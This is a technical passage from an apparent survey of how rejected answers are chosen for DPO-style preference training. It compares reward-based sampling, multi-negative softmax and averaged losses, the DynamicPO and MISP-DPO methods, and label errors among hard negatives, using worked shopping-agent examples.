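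Chen and Yuille also varied the number of refresh rounds, in which they drew new negatives from the partly trained policy. The 2-billion-parameter model improved over several rounds and then began to overfit. The 4-billion-parameter model improved more slowly and did not clearly overfit, while the 9-billion-parameter model reached its best result after one round. Chen and Yuille suggest that a larger model's first mistakes are already close to the distinctions it needs to learn. But the largest model also had little room to improve, since it scored 92.2% before the first round and 94.1% at the end.

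### The lowest reward among samples

An open-ended chat response has no single right answer to compare with, so developers often score samples with a reward model. They draw $n$ responses to each prompt from the policy, prefer the highest-scoring one and reject the lowest. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected lowest score is

$$\mu - e_n\sigma, \qquad e_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

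where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ the probability of a value below $z$. The integral gives the expected highest of $n$ draws, and by symmetry the lowest lies equally far below the mean. As $n$ grows, the rejected response gets worse and easier to tell from a good one. It also gets stranger: the lowest of 400 samples is the sort of response that the policy gives about once in 400 attempts, so training against it prevents few of the policy's usual mistakes.

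Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested the effect of larger pools on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their measure was AlpacaEval 2, in which an automatic judge compares responses to 805 questions with those of a baseline model. All the win rates below are length-controlled, which corrects for the tendency of such judges to favour long responses. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a win rate of 23.75% before preference training and the following results after it:

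| Samples per prompt | Expected lowest score, in standard deviations below the mean | Win rate, highest against lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 45.23% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 46.88% |
| 60 | 2.32 | 42.98% |
| 200 | 2.75 | 43.11% |
| 400 | 2.97 | 42.01% |

The middle column comes from the formula above. Xiao and colleagues use the approximation $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, which is meant for very large pools and gives 1.79 for five samples, over 50% too high. With 805 questions, a difference of a point or two could be chance, and so could the rise from 5 to 20 samples. But the results for 60, 200 and 400 samples are all lower, even though the preferred responses had higher reward scores. Of the other models, one fluctuated without improving and the two Mistral models eventually declined.

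To find out which half of the pair was responsible, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 responses per prompt and picked seven: the highest, the lowest, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side. Seven responses allow 21 pairings, and the researchers trained each of the four models on each pairing, which made 84 trained models. In most cases the best pairing combined the responses two standard deviations above and below the mean. It gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 48.18%. They then repeated about half of the pairings on this model with 400 samples:

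| Rejected response | Preferred: highest score | Preferred: two deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.01% | 39.35% |
| Two deviations below the mean | 49.09% | 50.71% |
| One deviation below | 48.27% | 48.41% |
| Mean | 48.21% | 46.79% |
| One deviation above | 42.32% | 35.15% |
| Two deviations above | 28.42% | – |

Xiao and colleagues call it crucial to take the rejected response from two standard deviations below the mean score. But when the preferred response is the highest-scoring one, results differ by only 0.9 points for rejected responses between that level and the mean. They differ by 3.9 points in the right-hand column. In both columns, the big drops come when the rejected response has one of the very lowest scores or a score well above the mean, so a developer who avoids those can probably choose anywhere in between.

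It is less clear why the lowest-scoring responses work badly as rejected responses. Xiao and colleagues argue that a large difference in reward saturates the DPO loss, which leaves little to learn and encourages overfitting. But their derivation uses the difference in the reward model's scores in place of DPO's own reward gap, which starts at zero for every pair, however far apart the scores are. The Llama runs also used a $\beta$ of 0.01, so the log ratio of the two responses' probabilities must change by 500 before the gap reaches 5. Some overfitting is still plausible, because the training loss fell furthest for pairs that combined the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The lowest-scoring responses could also do badly because they are odd.

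With 200 samples, they also tried choosing the responses closest to three and four standard deviations below the mean. These gave 44.10% and 43.61%, close to the result from choosing the lowest-scoring response. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of 200 lies on average 2.75 standard deviations below the mean, so the response closest to four below would usually be the lowest-scoring one.

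Xiao and colleagues recommend preferring the best of all $n$ samples and rejecting the lowest of five random ones. They describe the lowest of five as an effective stand-in for the position two standard deviations below the mean, but it averages only 1.16 below and is two or more below in about 11% of cases. Reaching an average of two would take about 27 samples. Results vary little in this range, so the difference probably has little effect. With this rule, all four models improved as the pool grew from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 100. But only the pool for preferred responses grew, so the improvement doesn't show that drawing more negatives helps.

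The size of the benefit is also uncertain. The best result with the highest-scoring response, 49.09%, is 3.9 points above what Xiao and colleagues obtained with five samples. They followed the set-up of Meng and colleagues, who had reported 48.2% for DPO on the same model, also with five samples. The two groups' results for nominally the same method therefore differed by about 3 points, almost as much as the improvement from the better rule.

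### Failures from a second agent

Long tasks produce failed attempts without any special search for negatives, and *NAT* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned agents on failed as well as successful attempts. Many failures teach little because the agent went wrong early and never came near the goal. *Co-Evolving Agents* (Jung, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) trained a second agent to fail in more useful ways, using DPO on pairs of failed attempts to make it favour the one with the higher reward. The main agent then trained with both agents' failures as rejected answers, and also on pairs of failures in which the better one was preferred.

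In one example, the task was to buy a machine-washable curtain of a given size for under $60. An agent trained in the ordinary way bought an early search result without checking whether it was washable, and earned a reward of 0.50. The second agent compared several pages, checked the material, size and price, and earned 0.75. Jung and colleagues do not say what was wrong with the second purchase, and a failure with no visible error is hard to tell from a mislabelled negative.

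Each agent made one attempt per task, so there was no pool of attempts to rank. Jung and colleagues counted failures with a reward above 0.6 as hard negatives. The ordinary method trains on expert attempts paired with the agent's own failures. Compared with that method, using the second agent raised hard negatives' share of all attempts from 22.7% to 25.0% in online shopping, from 5.4% to 14.1% in simulated science tasks, and from 3.2% to 7.5% in database queries.

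The main agent, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, improved by between 3.7 and 6.5 points on the four tests. Jung and colleagues report an average gain of 5.8 points, but the four gains they list average 4.7. Hardness probably does not explain the whole gain, because the reward in online shopping rose from 63.0 to 66.7 while the share of hard negatives there hardly changed. Other possible explanations are that the second agent's failures were more numerous and more varied, and that the pairs of two failures were new. The extra parameters probably did not cause the gain, because the shopping reward was 62.8 when Jung and colleagues replaced the second agent with one trained in the ordinary way. That result does not distinguish between the other explanations.

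### The nearest answer that is statistically worse

Where outcomes are noisy, a candidate can score worse than the preferred answer by bad luck. Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vacuum*, addressed this problem with a significance test. They worked on generative engine optimisation, which means rewriting a web page so that AI systems that answer questions from web sources cite it more. Their policy recommends which of 15 rewriting strategies to combine, such as adding quotations or statistics. For each training page, they tried up to 50 of the 32,768 possible combinations. They rewrote the page once for each combination, had a language model answer the query five times, and recorded the page's average visibility $\mu$ with its standard error $\mathrm{SE}$. To compare the best combination $c$ with another one $i$, they calculated the statistic from Welch's test:

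$$t_i = \frac{\mu_c - \mu_i}{\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_c^2 + \mathrm{SE}_i^2}}$$

The combination with the highest average became the preferred answer if it beat the original page with a $t$ above 1.860. The candidates for the rejected answer were the combinations it beat by the same standard. Among them, Sourirajan and colleagues kept the one with the smallest Hamming distance, which is the number of strategies on which two combinations differ, and broke ties by choosing the smallest $t$.

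Suppose the best combination has an average of 32 and a standard error of 1. A second combination differs in one strategy and averages 30.5, with a standard error of 0.8. Its $t$ is 1.17, so it might be just as good, and the rule excludes it. A third differs in two strategies and averages 29, also with a standard error of 0.8, which gives a $t$ of 2.34. The rule chooses this one as the rejected answer over any combination that differs in three or more strategies, no matter how low their averages are.

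The threshold of 1.860 allows a 5% chance of error in a single comparison of two sets of five results with equal variance, but the rule makes up to 49 comparisons per page. If 20 of the candidates were really as good as the best one and the comparisons were independent, the rule would have a 64% chance of wrongly classifying at least one of them as worse. The preferred combination also has the highest of up to 50 noisy averages, so luck has probably inflated its score. A larger pool makes both problems worse. A developer who adopts this rule could divide the 5% by the number of comparisons, or test the chosen pair again on fresh responses.

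DPO on the mined pairs alone did not improve the policy. Its recommendations gave pages an average visibility of 24.12 after imitation and 23.92 after DPO. Sourirajan and colleagues then had a larger model write a justification for each combination of strategies, based on the search results, and included it in the training answers. Visibility then reached 29.27 after imitation and 32.62 after DPO. They conclude that two short lists of strategies differ too little for DPO to learn from. Choosing the smallest Hamming distance makes the lists as alike as possible, so the mining rule may have contributed to the problem, but they did not compare it with another rule in this experiment.

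### How much the rejected answer matters

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on the search for better negatives. The researchers collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairs of preferred and rejected responses. When the best response was always preferred, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 33.6% to 36.5%, depending on which of the other four was rejected. When the worst was always rejected, the win rate ranged from 25.8% to 36.5%, depending on which was preferred. These figures are averages of three runs on UltraFeedback, a large collection of prompts, and a smaller dataset showed the same pattern. Widening the difference in quality by changing only the rejected responses added 0.8 to 1.4 points, while using better preferred responses and keeping the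 difference similar added 7.1 to 8.7.

They also derived the policy that minimises the DPO loss, on the assumption that preferred and rejected answers are drawn independently:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ is how often an answer appears among the preferred answers, and $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ is how often it appears among the rejected ones. Suppose an answer makes up 0.1% of the preferred answers. The ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ is 0.01 if the answer makes up 10% of the rejected ones and 0.005 if it makes up 20%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises this ratio to the tenth power, so the trained policy would practically never give that answer in either case, and changing the mix of rejected answers from one to the other makes no practical difference.

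These results are more consistent with those of Xiao and colleagues than they seem. On average, the worst of five similar responses lies 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the second best lies about 0.5 above it. These positions are only approximate for Pan and colleagues' five responses, which came from several models, but they are in or near the range where Xiao and colleagues also found small differences. Xiao and colleagues' large losses came from the lowest of 60 or more samples and from rejected responses at least one standard deviation above the mean, which a set of five seldom contains. Their recommended rule also benefits from better preferred responses, as Pan and colleagues would predict.

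The source of the rejected response may matter more than its quality. When Pan and colleagues mixed in responses from the model they were training, so that these made up 10% of the data, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. This gain was larger than any they got by changing the quality of the rejected responses, but accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, fell by about 2 points. When the preferred responses were low-quality, the same mix added only 1.9 points to the win rate.

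Agentic-DPO also takes its negatives from the policy in training. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO with fixed preferred answers and rejected answers drawn at random from the current policy is close to continued imitation when $\beta$ is small. In their experiment, the two methods reached 37.6% and 35.8%. Chen and Yuille derive a similar result for the first training step. In the iPhone example, imitation changes the scores behind the agent's probabilities by +0.5 for the iPhone 16, −0.3 for the iPhone 16 Pro and −0.2 for everything else together. Random negatives from the policy produce changes in the same proportions on average, because half of the draws are the right answer and have no effect. If the developer always rejects the most likely mistake, the proportions become +1, −1 and 0, so training lowers only the iPhone 16 Pro's score, whereas imitation also lowers the scores of the other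 wrong answers.

Pan and colleagues did not test this kind of selection. They varied the overall quality of chat responses. A chat prompt usually has many good answers, while a web agent may have one right button and one tempting wrong one. Their formula is also undefined for any answer that is neither preferred nor rejected in the data. If the only rejected answer is the privacy link, the formula does not determine how often the trained agent will buy the iPhone 16 Pro.

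For chat responses, the evidence favours using extra samples to find a better preferred answer and taking the rejected answer from a handful of the policy's own samples. For an agent's actions, two to four samples per step seem to be enough. These experiments don't test whether the most likely mistake is a better negative than a random one. A direct test would have to use the same steps and the same amount of training for both.

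## How many rejected answers to train on for each preferred one

Agentic-DPO samples several wrong actions but trains on only one of them, and Peng and colleagues used their 20 hard negatives in imitation data. A developer who wants several rejected answers in the preference stage can pair each one separately with the same preferred answer, or use a loss that compares the preferred answer with all $k$ at once. Two losses that compare all $k$ at once differ sharply in how they treat hard negatives. Most experiments on them use recommender systems, in which a language model reads a list of what a user has watched, read or listened to and predicts the next item.

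### The softmax loss

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, started from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to rankings. The model builds a ranking from the top down. At each place, it draws one of the remaining answers with probability proportional to $\exp(r)$, where $r$ is the answer's reward.

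Data with one preferred answer and $k$ rejected ones only establishes who comes first. With two rejected answers, $a$ and $b$, the rankings $(w, a, b)$ and $(w, b, a)$ both agree with the data, and their probabilities add up to

$$\frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w}+e^{r_a}+e^{r_b}}\left(\frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a}+e^{r_b}}+\frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_a}+e^{r_b}}\right)$$

The bracket equals one, so only the first factor remains, and the same happens for any $k$. Chen and colleagues then replaced the reward with DPO's expression for it, in which the rescaling factor $Z(x)$ cancels as before. If $\Delta_i$ is the reward gap between the preferred answer and the $i$-th rejected one, the loss of their method, S-DPO, is

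$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{softmax}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w}+\sum_{i=1}^{k}e^{r_i}}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\Big(1+\sum_{i=1}^{k}e^{-\Delta_i}\Big)\right]$$

With one rejected answer, this loss is the same as the DPO loss. *STAIF* (2026) derives the same preference probability for training language models to follow complex instructions, so the loss can be used outside recommendation.

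### The averaged loss

Bai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Finetuning Large Language Model for Personalized Ranking*, made a simpler change. Their direct multi-preference optimisation (DMPO) keeps the DPO formula but replaces the rejected answer's reward with the mean reward of $k$ rejected answers. With $\bar\Delta$ for the mean of the $k$ gaps, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\Big(r_w-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}r_i\Big)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\big(1+e^{-\bar\Delta}\big)\right]$$

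This also reduces to DPO when $k = 1$. The gradients of the two losses have a common form,

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\big)\right]$$

and differ only in the weight of each rejected answer:

$$w_i^{\text{softmax}}=\frac{e^{-\Delta_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{-\Delta_j}},\qquad w_i^{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{k}\,\sigma(-\bar\Delta)$$

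The softmax loss gives a rejected answer less weight as its own gap widens, while the averaged loss gives every rejected answer the same weight, which depends only on the mean gap.

### An example with 15 negatives

Suppose a developer trains the shopping agent on a page where the preferred answer is the iPhone 16 and the 15 rejected ones are the iPhone 16 Pro and 14 elements like the privacy link. After some training, the gap is still 0 for the iPhone 16 Pro but has reached 5 for each of the others.

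Since $e^{-5}$ is about 0.0067, the denominator of the softmax weight is $1 + 1 + 14 \times 0.0067$, or 2.094, so the iPhone 16 Pro's weight is $1/2.094$. For the averaged loss, the mean gap is $70/15$, or 4.67. The logistic function turns this into a common factor of 0.0093, which the 15 rejected answers share equally.

| Method | Weight of the iPhone 16 Pro | Weight of each easy negative | iPhone 16 Pro's share of the total |
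|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.48 | 0.0032 | 91% |
| Averaged | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 7% |
| 15 separate DPO pairs | 0.50 | 0.0067 | 84% |

The softmax loss gives the iPhone 16 Pro answer about 770 times as much weight as the averaged loss does. Separate pairs do nearly as well as softmax here, because each pair has its own gap. Averaging the loss over the 15 pairs divides every weight by 15 but doesn't change each pair's share of the total.

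The two losses also give different impressions of progress during training. Suppose the agent learns nothing more about the iPhone 16 Pro but widens the 14 easy gaps from 5 to 10. The averaged loss falls from 0.0094 to 0.00009, which looks like excellent progress. The softmax loss falls from 0.74 to 0.69 and can't fall below $\ln 2$ until the gap for the iPhone 16 Pro begins to widen.

Softmax gives hard negatives much less extra weight when $\beta$ is low. The example assumes $\beta = 1$, the value Chen and colleagues used. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the same changes in probability, the gaps are 0 and 0.5. The iPhone 16 Pro's softmax weight is 0.095, against 0.058 for each easy negative, and its share of the total drops from 91% to 11%. Chen and colleagues also ran trials with three negatives and values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5. They found that low values reduced both accuracy and the share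 of valid outputs, and that high values kept the model from learning the ranking.

A negative can still be harmful when the reward gap is wide, because the implicit reward measures change since the reference model. Chen and colleagues describe hard negatives as those with a high implicit reward, which the model is more likely to recommend, but a negative with a low reward can also be likely. If the reference model preferred the iPhone 16 Pro, the wrong choice, to the iPhone 16 by 20 to 1 and training has made them equally likely, the gap at $\beta = 1$ is $\ln 20$, or about 3. In a single pair, the weight has already dropped from 0.5 to about 0.05, although the agent still buys the wrong phone as often as the right one. As with DPO, easy and hard negatives also start with equal weights, which are 1/16 each for 15 negatives.

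### Accuracy as the number of negatives grows

Chen and colleagues trained S-DPO models on LastFM, a collection of listening histories, with 1, 3, 5, 8, 10 and 15 negatives drawn at random from items the user had not chosen. Accuracy, measured as how often the model picked the user's actual next item from a list of candidates, kept rising up to 15 negatives. The researchers stopped there for lack of time and computing power.

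They also compared S-DPO with ordinary DPO on the same number of negatives:

| Training | LastFM (music) | MovieLens (films) | Goodreads (books) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one negative | 63.4% | 49.5% | 63.8% |
| DPO, three negatives in separate pairs | 64.1% | 49.5% | 66.3% |
| S-DPO, three negatives | 64.8% | 52.6% | 66.6% |

Most of the improvement on Goodreads came from having three negatives, and the softmax loss added little. On MovieLens, softmax seems to account for the whole gain, but the scores are all multiples of 1/95, so the test probably had 95 users, and the gain would be three users. The clearer benefit of the softmax loss is that it requires less computation, because it processes the preferred answer once for all $k$ negatives. For $k = 15$, it processes 16 answers, while separate pairs require 30.

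Chen and colleagues cite the faster fall in S-DPO's validation loss as further evidence for the method, but the comparison with DPO means little because the two losses start at different levels. Before training, the DPO loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.69, while S-DPO's softmax loss with $k$ negatives is $\ln(k+1)$, or 2.77 when $k = 15$.

Bai and colleagues tested the averaged loss with only 100 training examples per dataset. Adding negatives helped at first, but the benefit levelled off between three and five. They didn't try more than five, partly because longer lists took more computation to process and partly because users' histories contained a limited number of items.

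Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, added more negatives to the averaged loss and found that accuracy fell even as the training loss kept falling. They then repeated the experiment with up to 19 negatives, using the averaged loss, the softmax loss and a third multi-negative loss called MPPO. The table gives their results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on LastFM. The last column shows the results for their remedy, DynamicPO, which selects among the 19 negatives during training.

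| Loss | 1 negative | Best result | 19 negatives | 19 negatives, DynamicPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged (DMPO) | 62.2% | 63.3%, with 3 | 59.4% | 68.5% |
| MPPO | – | 69.2%, with 5 | 66.5% | 70.1% |
| Softmax (S-DPO) | 63.9% | 67.5%, with 19 | 67.5% | 68.4% |

The averaged and softmax losses are identical for a single negative, so their scores should match there. They differ by 1.7 points, which suggests that chance or some unreported detail can move a score by that much. Hu and colleagues tested on a tenth of LastFM's 1,220 histories, and a score near 65% on 122 histories has a standard error of about 4 points. Comparisons between models on the same histories are more precise, but the 1.1-point rise from one to three negatives under the averaged loss could easily be noise.

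The disadvantage of averaging over many negatives is better established, because it also appears on larger datasets. With 15 negatives, the averaged loss reached 53.5% on Goodreads, compared with 67.8% for the softmax loss. On Steam, a collection of video-game histories, the figures were 63.8% and 69.5%. The 53.5% on Goodreads is about 10 points below what Chen and colleagues obtained with a single negative.

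These sweeps used random negatives, so they do not show how many *mined* negatives to keep. With random negatives, every candidate drawn goes into training, so $n$ and $k$ are the same number. If 6.3% of random items are hard and they are spread evenly, a set of 3 has an 18% chance of containing at least one, and a set of 15 has a 62% chance. Much of the benefit of adding negatives could therefore come from the higher chance of including a hard one. That benefit disappears if the developer has already picked the hardest candidates from a large pool.

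### Whether easy negatives crowd out hard ones

Hu and colleagues attribute the decline to easy negatives, the rejected items to which the model already assigned a lower probability than the preferred item. They counted the others, with an equal or higher probability, as unresolved. During training with the averaged loss, unresolved negatives grew from 6.3% to 7.6% of the total. Their main experiments used 15 negatives for each preferred item, so about one was unresolved and the other 14 were easy.

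Their derivation splits the average gradient of the rejected items into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)=\frac{|S|}{k}\,\bar g_S+\frac{|B|}{k}\,\bar g_B$$

Here $S$ is the set of resolved negatives, $B$ is the set of unresolved ones, and $\bar g_S$ and $\bar g_B$ are the average gradients within each set. Because $S$ is more than ten times as large as $B$, it usually contributes most of the gradient, so training keeps lowering the scores of items that the model would not have recommended anyway.

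The argument is sound for the averaged loss, but it omits the larger effect. In the iPhone example, adding 14 easy negatives to a single hard one divides the hard one's weight by 15, which is the dilution in the formula. The easy negatives also raise the mean gap from 0 to 4.67. Because the loss depends on this average, the whole comparison counts as nearly settled, and the common factor $\sigma(-\bar\Delta)$ falls from 0.5 to 0.0093, which reduces the hard negative's weight by a further factor of 54.

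The softmax loss shows neither effect. With this loss, the same 14 easy negatives reduce the hard one's weight only from 0.50 to 0.48. This calculation is consistent with S-DPO's measured accuracy, which improved up to 19 negatives without a decline. Selecting negatives also helped least where the loss already favours hard ones. At 19 negatives, DynamicPO added 9.2 points to the averaged loss, 3.6 to MPPO and 0.9 to S-DPO. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that S-DPO may give less weight to negatives that the model has already separated from the preferred item.

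Hu and colleagues also tracked how often the preferred item's implicit reward was higher than that of every negative. Late in training, this happened in 42.8% of cases under the averaged loss and 70.5% with DynamicPO. So the averaged loss often left at least one negative with a reward at least as high as the preferred item's, even as the average gap widened. The rising share of unresolved negatives is weaker evidence, because it would also rise if training lowered the probability of the preferred items. They do not separate the two causes.

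### Keeping a small subset

DynamicPO chooses which negatives to use at each training step. If the model assigns any negatives a higher likelihood than the preferred item, DynamicPO trains on all of those. Otherwise, it clusters the negatives into three groups by log-likelihood and keeps the group with the highest. On average, this selection left 3.4 of the 15 negatives. A second mechanism lowers $\beta$ for the negatives that are hardest to distinguish from the preferred item.

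Selecting negatives accounts for most of the improvement. On LastFM, the averaged loss scored 58.5% with all 15 negatives. Selection alone raised this to 65.9%, adjusting $\beta$ alone to 58.8%, and doing both to 66.6%. A much simpler rule, keeping the three negatives to which the model assigned the highest probability, reached 64.9%.

Even the simple rule of keeping the three most likely of 15 negatives may gain little from their hardness. In the separate sweep of the averaged loss, three random negatives reached 63.3%, only 1.6 points less than the rule did. Most of the rule's 6.4-point gain over using all 15 may come from averaging over fewer negatives. The comparison is only approximate because Hu and colleagues ran the two experiments on different hardware, but a developer who uses the averaged loss can avoid most of the damage by keeping $k$ near three.

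*Mult-DPO* (2026), which extends preference training to users with several preferred items, provides evidence that harder negatives help in themselves. Its recommendations improved when the researchers drew new negatives from the current policy before each pass through the data, using a temperature of 0.1. That temperature usually means raising every probability to the tenth power, so an item twice as likely as another is drawn about 1,000 times as often.

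Choosing rejected answers purely by likelihood can fill the set with copies of one mistake. Suppose the page sells the iPhone 16 Pro in three colours and also has a case that the agent sometimes clicks, and all four have a gap of 0. Under softmax each has a weight of 0.2, so the distinction between the iPhone 16 and the Pro has three times as much influence as the one between the phone and its case, even though the agent may click the case as often as all three colours combined.

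*AMPO* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for responses that a language model samples for its own training. Including every sampled response in the loss would take too much computation, so the method scores each response, represents its meaning as a list of numbers, and keeps a small subset that covers both the extremes of reward and different meanings. Including the low extreme may be a drawback, because Xiao and colleagues found that the lowest-scoring response in a large pool made a poor rejected answer. But they used it as the only rejected answer, and it may do less harm as one of several.

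Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, published an explicit rule for choosing a varied set. Their method, MISP-DPO, trains models that answer questions about images. It keeps the preferred response fixed and varies the image, so that the model learns to give the response a higher probability with the right picture than with a wrong one. Starting from an empty set $T$, the rule repeatedly adds the candidate

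$$i^* = \arg\max_{i\notin T}\Big(s_i+\eta\,\min_{j\in T}\big(1-\cos(z_i,z_j)\big)\Big)$$

where $s_i$ scores the candidate by itself, $z_i$ represents how it differs from the preferred image, and $\eta$ sets the value of variety. The minimum measures how different the candidate is from the most similar one already in the set.

On the shopping page, suppose $s_i$ measures hardness and the set already contains the silver iPhone 16 Pro, which scores 1.0. The black one scores 0.98, but choosing it is almost the same mistake, so its distance from the silver one is only 0.02 and its total is 1.00 when $\eta = 1$. The iPhone 17 scores 0.8, but its distance of 0.3 brings its total to 1.10, so it is added next.

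Li and colleagues' own $s_i$ does not measure hardness in this sense. It is higher for images that differ strongly from the preferred one and for differences that a small network has trouble reconstructing. Their results are therefore better evidence for variety than for close resemblance. They chose three negative images for each of roughly 5,000 training examples and applied the method to LLaVA-1.5, a model with 7 billion parameters:

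| Training | Average improvement | Hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.0% |
| DPO on text responses only | 21.1% | 37.5% |
| With three random images | 22.2% | 36.5% |
| With three selected images | 30.1% | 32.3% |

Adding three random images barely improved on training with text, while adding the selected ones made a visible difference. The average of 30% overstates that difference, though. It is the mean of nine relative changes, and 11 of the 30 points come from a single HallusionBench measure that rose from 12.3% to 24.8%.

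The computation saved by using a small subset of negatives depends on when the developer selects the subset. With $k = 3$, the model processes four answers per training example instead of the 16 with $k = 15$. DynamicPO saves no computation because it calculates the likelihood of all 15 negatives before choosing among them. It used 0.85% more processor time than the averaged loss alone. A more efficient implementation could score all 16 answers and calculate gradients for only four. If calculating gradients takes twice as much computation as scoring, this would halve the computation per training step. Selecting the negatives in advance, for example by comparing page code, would cut it to a quarter but would not adapt as the policy's mistakes change.

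### Applying the results to agents and chatbots

A web agent's choice of element is fairly similar to the recommendation task, because both have short answers, a list of candidates and usually one target. The loss determines the weight on each negative in both tasks, so a developer who trains an agent on one tempting button and 14 irrelevant links should expect the averaged loss to give the button too little weight here too. The best number of negatives is less likely to be the same for both tasks. A page may contain two or three tempting elements, and a good mining procedure will find them without 15 random draws.

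Open-ended chat may have fewer easy negatives to distort an average, because a prompt has many acceptable responses and samples from a competent model are seldom as easy to dismiss as a privacy link. A low $\beta$ also makes the softmax loss weight rejected responses more evenly. At the 0.01 that Xiao and colleagues used for Llama, one rejected response would get just 1.6 times the weight of another even if their log-probability changes from the reference model differed by 50. A chat developer who wants training to concentrate on the hardest responses would therefore have to select them beforehand, whichever of the two losses is in use.

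## When a rejected answer was in fact right

A search for hard negatives also finds right answers mislabelled as wrong, like the sponsored iPhone 16, because the answers that most resemble a right answer include other right answers. Losses that give hard negatives more weight, such as softmax, then give these errors more weight too.

### How a larger pool collects right answers

Suppose each candidate independently has a 2% chance of being a right answer that nobody has marked as right. A pool of $n$ candidates then contains at least one such answer with probability $1 - 0.98^n$. If right answers always rank above wrong ones in similarity, a rule that keeps only the top candidate will pick a mislabelled negative whenever the pool contains one.

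| Pool size $n$ | Chance of at least one unmarked right answer | Mislabelled share, top candidate kept | Mislabelled share, top three kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 9.6% | 3% |
| 20 | 33% | 33% | 13% |
| 50 | 64% | 64% | 33% |

A negative drawn at random would be mislabelled 2% of the time at any pool size. The shares in the table are upper limits, because some right answers look nothing like the recorded one. For example, a search box and a category menu can both lead to the iPhone 16, but if the recorded answer is the search box, a similarity score would rank the menu low.

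The independence assumption matters too, because duplicate listings tend to occur together, so a few pages may have many and most pages none. If one page in ten has 20% unmarked right answers and the others have none, the average is still 2%, but a pool of 50 contains at least one unmarked right answer in only 10% of cases. The errors are then fewer but concentrated on certain kinds of page, where the agent repeatedly learns to reject right answers.

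### The trade-off between hardness and correct labels

Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020) describe this trade-off for contrastive learning in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*. In contrastive learning, a network learns to place similar items close together and others far apart. They wanted negatives that belong to a different class from the item in question but that the network currently places close to it. Without class labels, these aims conflict, because the closest items are the most likely to belong to the same class.

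Their method draws a negative $x^-$ for the item $x$ with probability

$$q(x^-) \propto e^{\gamma\, s(x,\,x^-)}\, p(x^-)$$

where $p$ is how common the item is in the data, $s$ is its similarity to $x$ according to the current network, and $\gamma$ sets the hardness. (Robinson and colleagues write $\beta$, which has another meaning in DPO.) Suppose that 2% of items belong to the same class with a similarity of 0.9, and the rest have a similarity of 0.5. At $\gamma = 0$, 2% of the negatives are mislabelled. The share rises to 13% at $\gamma = 5$ and 53% at $\gamma = 10$.

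To compensate, the method estimates how much of the loss comes from items of the same class and subtracts it. It has no labels, so it uses altered copies of $x$, such as crops of the same photograph, to represent the whole class. The formula also assumes that the same-class share stays at its original level, 2% in the example, although raising $\gamma$ increases that share. Both approximations are more harmful when the negatives are harder.

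Moderately hard negatives helped in the experiments. On the STL10 image dataset, classification accuracy was up to 7.3 points higher than with random negatives and 3.2 points higher than with the correction alone. Raising $\gamma$ further did not reliably help. But when Robinson and colleagues used the true labels to choose the matching items, accuracy rose with $\gamma$ until it levelled off. This suggests that very hard negatives had done harm mainly because many were mislabelled, although the true labels also gave the network better matching pairs to learn from.

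Recommender data has a similar weakness. The S-DPO experiments took negatives from items the user had not chosen, but a person who has not watched a film may never have been offered it. If 2% of the unchosen films would have suited the user, a set of 15 random negatives includes at least one of them 26% of the time. Drawing negatives according to the policy's own probabilities, as Mult-DPO does, should raise that percentage, because a good recommender gives high probabilities to films the user would like. Mult-DPO's better test results don't rule out this harm, because tests that score a recommender against recorded choices count a suitable but unwatched film as a mistake. A film the user saw listed and skipped is better evidence of dislike than one the user was never shown.

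### How label errors change the DPO loss

Studies of label errors in DPO usually assume reversed pairs, in which the answer marked as preferred is really the worse one. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of pairs is reversed and that the policy gives all pairs of this type the same reward gap $\Delta$. The average loss is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

and it is lowest where $\sigma(\Delta) = 1-\varepsilon$, which gives

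$$\Delta^* = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

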